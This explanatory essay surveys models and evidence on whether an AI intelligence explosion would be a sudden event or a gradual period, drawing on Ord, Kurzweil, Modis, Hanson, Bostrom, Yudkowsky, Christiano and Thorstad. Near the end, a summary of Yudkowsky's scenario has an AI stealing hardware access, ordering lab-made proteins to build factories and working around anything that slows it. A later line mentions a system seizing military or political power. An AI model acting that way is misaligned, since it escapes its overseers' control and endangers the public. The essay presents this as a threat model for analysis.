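In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff was one of the first to model how machines could speed up the research that makes computing cheaper. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when the research community is the size it was then, and that it halves proportionally faster as AI systems enlarge the community. In his equations, the community becomes infinitely large after about 4.5, 11 or 21.5 years at three levels of spending, the highest 100 times the lowest. Spending has so little effect because falling costs soon let even a small budget buy an enormous number of artificial researchers.

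Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that his own equations relied on engineers continuing to find radically new kinds of hardware. But he thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold in the 11 years.

Ord gives a simpler version of the idea, in which AI systems do all the work of speeding up computers and the first doubling of speed takes 24 months. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. These times add up to 48 months, when speed becomes infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, speed keeps growing without ever becoming infinite.

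| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Months elapsed, no floor | Months elapsed, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 51 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.6 | 54 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 | 57 |
| All later doublings | Rises without limit | Completed by month 48 | Never completed |

The two versions are identical for the first 45 months. Without a floor, infinitely many doublings take place in the next three months, making month 48 the Singularity in the most literal sense. With the floor, month 48 is just the end of the fifth doubling, and speed keeps doubling every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. Someone living through this version would see the growth rate rise for three and a half years and then stay constant at a very high level. The Singularity would be a period, with no single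 date on which everything changed.

The floor determines how long the period lasts and how much it feels like a period rather than a single event. With a floor of one month, growth would settle at about 4,000-fold a year. With a floor of one day, speed would double every day from about the end of the fourth year, multiplying more than a thousandfold every ten days. Most people would call that an event, even though the curve would still have no singular point. Ord's theorem rules out a literal infinity whenever there is a floor, but to rule out a sudden jump in the ordinary sense, we need to know that the floor is weeks or months rather than hours.

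Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI vary enormously in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out soon unless the slower parts improve too. This is an engineering judgement, and someone who believed that software changes alone could greatly improve AI would expect a much shorter minimum generation time.

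The example also assumes that every round doubles the speed. If a round always takes three months but multiplies speed by 2, then 4, then 8, growth keeps accelerating after the floor is reached. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear.

### Ord's four phases

Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would improve AI by a constant proportion. If so, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases, which he numbers zero to three.

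| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Humans do the research. | Exponential at a human pace |
| 1 | AI does more and more of the research, and the generation time falls. | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | AI does all the research, but the generation time has stopped falling. | Exponential at a machine pace |
| 3 | AI approaches some limit on its capability. | Slowing towards a plateau |

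In the example with the three-month floor, phase 1 lasts until the doubling time stops falling, and phase 2 is the 16-fold annual growth that follows. The example has no phase 3 because nothing limits the computers' speed. Ord expects real systems to reach a ceiling eventually, though not necessarily one set by the limits of intelligence.

Equations with a finite-time singularity can describe phase 1 quite well, because the generation time falls towards zero for a while. Extending them into phase 2 would be a mistake, because they would give an infinite value at a date when growth had stopped accelerating.

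The boundaries between phases are also poor candidates for a decisive moment. Automation would probably spread gradually from one research task to the next, so phase 1 has no obvious starting date. Phase 1 ends when progress stops speeding up, but observers might not notice this until several doublings later.

### What A measures

All these arguments depend on what A measures, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. The same machines can improve exponentially on one scale and linearly on another.

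In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten noted that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He thought it very plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would grow like t log t, barely faster than a straight line, and Good's explosion would not happen.

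Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 gives about a hundred to one. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Converting Felten's formula in the same way turns t log t into t^t, which grows faster than any exponential. The same progress can therefore be described as "barely more than linear" when measured in Elo or "faster than exponential" when measured in odds.

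If a quantity grows beyond every limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Felten's formula has no such finite-time singularity on either scale, so that part of his case holds. But his claim that growth would be slow depends on the scale, so it needs a further argument that his scale is the one that matters, for instance because it tracks how quickly one machine can design the next.

Other changes of scale can turn very modest progress into a singularity. Ord's example is a machine's average time between failures. If the machine's success rate rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 100 percent at t = 1, it fails on average once in every 1/(1 − t) attempts, which is once in 10 at t = 0.9 and once in 100 at t = 0.99. This is the same curve as in the worked example with p = 2. At t = 1 the time between failures becomes infinite, although the machine has only stopped making mistakes on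 one kind of task.

In physics, a coordinate singularity is an infinity that comes from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it would disappear in different coordinates. Ord thinks the same problem could affect the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress based on the length of the tasks a system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas.

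Other abilities could also lag behind a real singularity in a narrower quantity. If AI made its own software infinitely efficient, it would in effect have unlimited computing power. Ord doubts this would be enough for tasks whose answers are hard to check, because recent systems have learned so much from problems whose answers can be checked automatically.

### Growth that institutions can't keep up with

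Growth can be dangerously fast without a singularity, or even without any change in the shape of the growth curve. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times faster, with no further speedup after that. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade did before. In July 2026, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that using AI to do AI research probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he said he finds an explosion credible and thinks even a temporary acceleration would add to the risks.

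Solomonoff had a similar worry in 1985. He listed the inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. A person might need years to understand any one of them. He pointed out that governments had handled nuclear energy badly despite having decades to think about it.

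In the example with the three-month floor, a law that takes two years to pass would come into force when computers were 256 times as fast as when drafting began. Regulators could not learn much from the faults of one generation of AI before the next replaced it. A short lead in time would also become a large lead in speed. A developer six months behind its rival would have computers 84 percent as fast if speed doubled every 24 months, but only 25 percent as fast if it doubled every three.

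## Whether history shows accelerating change

Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known argument that technological change has always been speeding up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) proposed that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, accelerates because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. Success also attracts money, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

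The law also predicts that a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip will give exponential growth until nobody can improve it further, and that a different method will then take over. Kurzweil counted chips as the fifth such method in computing. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another method to continue the trend.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) objected that computing is a poor guide to other fields. Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. In other fields, extrapolation can go badly wrong. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40. Some enthusiasts concluded that sending information this way would be as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send anything, and researchers could not remove that obstacle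 without understanding far more about how brains produce thoughts.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's case that his law of accelerating returns extends beyond computing relies on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones in the history of life and technology, with how long ago each one happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, while fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step representing a factor of ten, and the points fall close to a straight line.

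If such a line has a slope of one, the gap after each milestone is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present, and the rate of milestones would become infinite at the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis in the *Journal of Big History*, likewise describes the series as a curve with a mathematical singularity. The rate doubles each time the remaining time halves, unlike in the steady exponential that people often take this for, where every doubling takes the same time. A doubling takes a thousand years when two thousand years remain, and a decade only when twenty years remain. Kurzweil did say that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but his figure of one doubling per decade applies only to the last stretch of the line.

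A chart of accelerating change ends on the date someone draws it, and Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, he would have found a Singularity due in 1800. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists 14 milestones from the taming of fire to AI, which we can use to check this. The table shows each gap between the milestones from farming to the transistor as a share of the time that remained until 2000, and then until 1800.

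| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Share of time to 2000 | Share of time to 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 46% | 47% |
| Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 53% | 56% |
| Classical thought | 2,536 | 1,121 | 44% | 48% |
| Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 66% | 76% |
| Renaissance, printing | 487 | 287 | 59% | 100% |
| Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 52% | – |
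| Modern physics | 97 | 46 | 47% | – |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 90% | – |

If the percentages were equal, the line would be perfectly straight. Both columns vary, but a factor of two is hardly visible on a chart that spans ten powers of ten. Franklin's chart would have looked about as straight as Kurzweil's, even though nothing became infinite in 1800.

Logarithmic axes also make a straight line likely. The gap after a milestone cannot be longer than the time from that milestone to the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point would lie far below it only if the list included two milestones close together in the distant past. People who compile such lists tend to merge these into one, but rarely merge recent events. Kurzweil's chart has separate points for the computer and the personal computer, which a historian in the year 5000 might well treat as a single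 invention. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber similarly warned in 2007 that differences in how people remember recent and distant events could create an illusion of acceleration.

Kurzweil replied to the charge of hand-picking by combining fifteen lists of key events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed in their dates and in which events they included, so the points were scattered around the line, but the trend was the same. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Kurzweil chose events to suit his theory, but a weaker one to the problem of memory, because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from roughly the same date. The lists were also not all independent, since two were by Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who wrote the list of 14.

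### Counting the milestones that should have followed

Modis had condensed such lists into 28 clusters of events, which Kurzweil reproduced in his book, but Modis became one of the book's sharpest critics. He pointed out that if milestones had been arriving exponentially faster, more of them would fall in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he later checked the trend against what had happened. An exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. A trend that was levelling off predicted the next one around 2033.

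This counts against Kurzweil's chart, but it doesn't show that change is slowing. Modis chooses which events qualify, and someone who included the smartphone would score the test differently. He has since counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the slowing trend predicted. In the 2026 paper, Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the first thirteen milestones and expects the next cluster around 2050, with a smaller effect than AI's. But the curve peaks at milestone 13.7, beyond the last point he fitted. The last three gaps between milestones on his list are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the decline he forecasts has not yet appeared in his data.

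### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis has a more general reason to expect a slowdown. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left, and this produces an S-shaped curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Rumours follow this pattern because they spread fastest when many people have heard them and many others have not.

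The early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. When a quantity following the S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent higher, and Modis thought most people would notice the difference at about that point. By then, the quantity can grow only about another sevenfold or eightfold. Modis noted that an exponential has no "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's term, but if the knee means the time when a technology begins to affect society seriously, he placed it between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. Growth from there would be at most about fourteenfold, which is far too little for a Singularity.

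The calculation assumes that a technology has to use up about a tenth of its potential before it matters much. This was true of Modis's examples, such as American oil production, but we can know it only once we know the ceiling. If the data haven't started to level off, they are compatible with a ceiling ten or a million times higher.

Modis's own forecasts show how unreliable these estimates can be. Using data up to 1988, he correctly predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 percent of deaths in the United States. But he also thought that US internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, and that use outside the US and the European Union would rise from 18 to only 33 percent in ten years, though he expected another wave of growth later. By 2024, about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

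Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually bends, but points out that the bend need not come just when someone is analysing the trend. One of its examples is the *World Energy Outlook*, which predicted year after year that additions of solar power would level off, while the additions kept growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to a measure of AI capabilities and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released did much better than their curve implied.

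Kurzweil accounted for S-curves in his law, under which a new method takes over when the old one is exhausted. Modis replied that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one, which also flattens. Both could be right. They disagree about how far away the larger curve's limit is, which can't be determined from the shape of the curve so far.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output is a less arbitrary measure than a list of milestones, though estimates of it are rough for most of history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output over two million years as a series of exponentials. Within each era, or "growth mode", the economy doubles at a constant rate. Then a new way of producing things appears, grows much faster than the rest of the economy and eventually dominates.

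Hanson gave round figures ten years later in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Farming therefore sped up growth by a factor of roughly 250, and industry by a further factor of 60.

If another transition brought a similar speed-up, we could find the new doubling time by dividing 15 years by each factor:

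- 15 years ÷ 250 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks.
- 15 years ÷ 60 = 0.25 years, or three months.

Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from these figures. That range is closer to what his 1998 paper implies, because there he estimated that industrial growth would eventually settle at a doubling time of 6.3 years.

The extrapolation depends heavily on the model. Hanson first tried adding exponentials together, which required four of them and gave a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. He preferred a model that combines an old economy x and a new one y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is large, output switches abruptly from one to the other, and when a is close to 0, the change is very gradual. With this formula, three exponentials were enough, and the next doubling time was 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Both models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7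 percent.

In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial revolution was a more gradual acceleration than the start of farming. The fitted values of a were 0.094 for the industrial revolution and 2.4 for farming. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with hunters for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-exponential version forecast 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the full arrival of industrial growth around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the timing was less reliable than the growth rates.

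### One long acceleration

Other economists see a single process rather than Hanson's separate modes. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer started from the fact that everyone can use an idea once one person has had it. A larger population therefore produces more useful ideas. For most of history, better technology meant more food, which allowed the population to grow and produce still more ideas. In the simplest version of the model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic.

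Kremer found that for most of the record since one million BC, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region, Europe, Asia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. This comparison is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on dating a long series of inventions.

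The relationship between population size and growth rate stopped holding once people became rich enough to choose smaller families. With eight billion people, Kremer's estimate would imply population growth of about 4 percent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 percent. In his full model, however, population growth eventually falls as incomes rise.

David Roodman extended this approach from population to economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found that the economy doubled faster, on average, as it grew. His model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible paths instead of a single curve. When fitted to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives 2047 as the median date for output to become infinite. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola had reached infinity in 2004. Roodman took the 2047 result as a sign that rapid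 change is possible, not as a literal forecast.

According to Roodman's post, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. That is very fast by medieval standards, but 19 years is longer than the 15-year doubling time Hanson gives. If growth were still accelerating, the latest doubling should have been the shortest.

### Slower growth since about 1970

Robert Gordon documented the slowdown in the United States in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Output per hour of work rose by about 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1920 and 2.8 percent from 1920 to 1970, but only 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014. He argued that electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once, and that computers have changed a narrower part of it.

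Nordmann reached a similar conclusion by comparing his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Over the same period, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had mainly witnessed the spread of computing. He also rejected economic growth as evidence of faster invention, because new markets and a finer division of labour raise output too.

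His comparison is open to the same objection as Kurzweil's chart, because he chose the inventions. He also wrote it in 2008, so we can't use it to judge how today's AI will compare with electric light. The fall in child mortality is better evidence, because the rate in rich countries is now too low to fall by that much again.

William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in economic data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computers and software can replace other inputs easily enough, they will take over a growing share of the economy, and growth will speed up as they improve. Productivity growth should then be rising, and a growing share of income should go to owners of capital instead of workers. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income had been rising, but too slowly to suggest a singularity within the next few decades. His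 results show that the earlier growth of computing hadn't set off an economic singularity. They don't settle whether AI will, because his data end before the AI systems of the 2020s came into wide use.

### How much the record can support

The evidence for acceleration is strongest over thousands of years. Output doubles far more often now than it did in the farming era, and no plausible correction to the ancient figures would reverse that. The exact shape of the acceleration is much less certain. Hanson's series has 54 data points, only two of which come from before 10,000 BC, so nearly all of the hunting era depends on two population estimates. The economic historian Brad DeLong derived early output from population by assuming how income and population growth were related. In a discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who built one long-run model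 conceded that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

Forecasters also have no agreed rule for choosing which part of the record to extend. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found it unclear whether they should rely on the long acceleration, which suggests that growth could speed up again, or the recent stagnation, which suggests that it won't without some new cause. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that could replace human labour.

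The past accelerations look more like periods than events. The change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries, but each was over in less time than the previous economy took to double. If the next acceleration followed that pattern, it would take less than 15 years. Hanson calculated that if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth.

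Two transitions are too few to say when a third will come. In a later version of his paper, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He estimated dates for the next transition by assuming that the industrial era would see as much growth as one of the earlier eras. Depending on the era and model he used, the dates included 1963, 1996, 2032, 2072 and 2162.

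## The case for a sudden jump and the replies to it

Farming and industry sped up growth without changing inventors' brains. People who expect a sudden jump think this makes history a poor guide to AI. If machines can improve the intelligence that produces new technology, the next transition could take days instead of centuries.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a sudden jump in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". According to AI Impacts, he defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Thorstad (2024), one of his critics, reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom considers a moderate or fast takeoff highly likely.

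### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom's argument starts from a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a team supplies 100 units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes 20, intelligence rises by 5 units a year. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would raise that to 10.

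While humans do all the work, effort grows only as fast as a project can hire people. Once the system contributes to its own design, every improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one. This feedback alone does not produce an explosion. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) stays constant, growth is exponential, and the doubling time could be long.

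Bostrom therefore added a stronger assumption, that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supposed that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before for the same effort, so the effort needed per unit halves each time. Recalcitrance is then proportional to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence.

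Now let the system join in. If human effort stays at 1 and the system contributes I, the relation becomes dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k is set so that humans alone would double I every 18 months. Starting from the point where the system contributes as much as the humans, the results are:

| Intelligence (I) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months elapsed | 0 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 17.97 | 18 |

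The fastest growth comes at the end, when intelligence rises a hundredfold in under two and a half months. The equation is also least trustworthy there, because it lets rounds of improvement become infinitely short, and Ord's work on generation times gives good reason to doubt that they can.

### When improvement might get easier

Bostrom gave five reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could quickly simplify the copy or make more copies. An AI that had learned from a small body of text could read a whole library. Developers could run it on more or faster hardware. A single software insight could supply the last missing piece. Finally, a system could become good enough at general reasoning to work on itself.

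The third reason is strongest when there is a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power exists than the right software would need. The later the software arrives, the more sudden its effects could be. Suppose researchers discover how to write a human-level AI when the available computers could run 100,000 copies of it. Their artificial workforce could go from zero to 100,000 almost as soon as they loaded the software. If they had made the discovery when the computers could run only one copy, and computing power then doubled every two years, reaching 100,000 would have taken 33 years.

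An overhang gives a system more power without necessarily making it more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By that definition, an AI that takes control of a thousand more computers is no more intelligent than before, though it could do much more research.

*Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong post about Bostrom's chapter, found the case for a faster takeoff weak. It argued that overhangs of hardware and reading material happen only once and that both had probably been used up already, so the case would have to rest on an enormous increase in effort. Thorstad, who is more critical, thinks the first three reasons describe ordinary improvements that nobody has shown to be large or lasting enough, and that the other two restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it. He points out that humanity has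 had the whole Library of Congress to read and has made only limited progress from it.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the same dispute as one about the return on an investment. An AI can invest its intellectual work in getting more computing power or better algorithms, which let it do more intellectual work, and the question is how much more.

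He extended his earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction by describing the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The crucial quantity, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. As the team slowly withdrew a control rod, the neutron level rose and levelled off several times. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said the level would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

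At that point k was 1.0006, and the reaction was slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The size of the return and the delay before it arrives both matter, as in Ord's analysis.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 because returns shrink too quickly. For example, if an AI's return were the natural logarithm of the work it invested, 1,000 units would return 6.908. Reinvesting that would raise the return to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns arrive quickly.

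Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns need not shrink comes from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although the later brains were far more capable. In a LessWrong post introducing the paper, he added that brains probably grew because evolution had improved their wiring, which made extra size more useful.

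The fossil record is reasonable evidence against a steep rise in difficulty between apes and humans. It does not show how hard it is to go beyond human intelligence, because no animal has done so. Natural selection also works very differently from engineering, and its methods did not improve as brains did, so the fossils do not show whether a feedback loop would accelerate.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could repeatedly use its intelligence to increase that intelligence, which humans have never been able to do. Humans have used the gains from farming, science and computing for almost everything except enlarging their brains or speeding up their neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software within days, and could buy or steal access to far more hardware without waiting for new factories. In his scenario, the AI can predict protein structures by the time these quick gains run out. It emails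 DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and then much faster processors.

The scenario also includes a reply to people who expect obstacles to slow an AI down. Unlike uranium, which can't push a control rod back out, a capable agent looks for ways around whatever is slowing it. But wanting to get around an obstacle doesn't make the agent able to. For example, a laboratory that needs 72 hours to make a protein will still need 72 hours if a superintelligence orders it.

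### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and debated it in person in 2011. Hanson, the economist whose growth modes suggest that another acceleration is possible, doubted that it would start inside one project.

Hanson thinks innovation mostly consists of many small improvements that spread between competitors. A thousand improvements of 1 percent each would make a system about 21,000 times better. But a team ten improvements ahead of its rivals would lead by only about 10 percent, and they could copy, buy or rediscover its discoveries. A decisive lead requires either one very large insight or a long run of small ones that nobody else can get.

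Yudkowsky used "combustion" for what he took to be roughly Hanson's view, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this account, no single AI would matter much beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so most progress in AI would come from the rest of the world for some time. AI would do a small share of the world's mental work at first and a larger share as it got cheaper. Hanson still expected the economy eventually to keep doubling at intervals of between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagree much more about where the acceleration would happen and who would control it than about whether it would be dramatic.

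Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump depends on compounding. A project that makes itself more intelligent also gets better at making the next improvement, so a small lead could grow. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that such a lead could be hard to detect at first, because the project might need few outside resources. But the project would pull away from the others only if improving itself was its fastest way to advance. If it could progress faster by trading with other projects or using their discoveries, it would tend to advance along with them.

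### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano objects to the idea of a sudden jump because, before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will normally have built one that is slightly worse. That system would also be extremely valuable, so people would already be using it widely. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that weaker systems "will already have radically transformed the world" before very powerful ones arrive. His objection doesn't depend on how quickly ideas spread.

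Fermi's reactor shows how Christiano's argument could fail. An hour before the reactor became self-sustaining, it was only slightly worse by any measure of its construction, yet its output always levelled off. If AI has a similar threshold, such as the ability to do research without human help, the version just below it might have only a modest effect. The argument is stronger where value rises steadily with ability, as it does for much office work. A system that can do 90 percent of a job is useful even if a person has to do the rest.

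Christiano also proposed a way to measure the disagreement. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. Neither has happened yet. If the four-year doubling comes first, that would support the period view, because people would have lived through several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme stage. A one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling would support the event view.

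*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning a gradual takeoff might give. Suppose AI can replace humans perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. For simplicity, the table keeps human output at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
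| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and would more than double if human output also grew at its ordinary rate. The period view therefore passes the test, even though growth looks normal in year 1 and the economy doubles in year 5 alone. AI output triples every year, so no year stands out as the point of change. If it quadrupled every year instead, AI would add only about 50 percent to total output in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the result would support the event view.

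The test can also classify a gradual change as sudden if it happens quickly. Suppose growth rose smoothly from 5 percent to 100 percent in three years, as in Hanson's estimate of how fast a new growth mode could take hold. Total growth over the four years before the doubling year would be only about 70 percent, so the test would favour the event view even though the change had no decisive moment.

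The economy could also lag behind AI. If companies were slow to adopt new systems, AI could improve steadily for five years with little effect on output, then cause output to double in a year. Or a system could seize military or political power while output was still growing at 3 percent. The test measures how abruptly the economy changes, which is only one of the things people fear from a sudden jump.

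Forecasters who expect a gradual takeoff may still expect a short one. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimated the time from AI that could do 20 percent of the world's intellectual tasks to AI that could do all of them, assuming the latter arrives by 2100. It gave a 10 percent chance of less than three months, 25 percent of less than a year, 50 percent of less than three years and 80 percent of less than ten. The three-month figure was the least certain. On these numbers, the transition would most likely take between one and ten years.

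### Thorstad's five arguments

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence. He objects to the claim that their intelligence would then grow extremely fast for long enough to leave humans far behind.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Some advocates expect machines to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. An explosion would have to be faster still. He thinks that such an unusual claim starts with a low probability and that its defenders need strong evidence to raise it.

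Thorstad next argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people working on them.

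The argument from bottlenecks is that a process can't run faster than its slowest essential part allows. If a computer program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can speed up without limit, and one-tenth on a step they can't speed up at all, the program can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

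His fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips were already only about ten atoms wide. Packing in more transistors creates heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Engineers may find ways around such limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

Lastly, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument depends on the choice of scale, as Ord showed with Elo ratings. In reply, Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure of intelligence that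 has grown exponentially and to explain why growth on that measure would bring the powers they predict.

### What the history of chips implies for Bostrom

Thorstad also found a mistake in Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom assumed that steady doubling had come from constant effort. But between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

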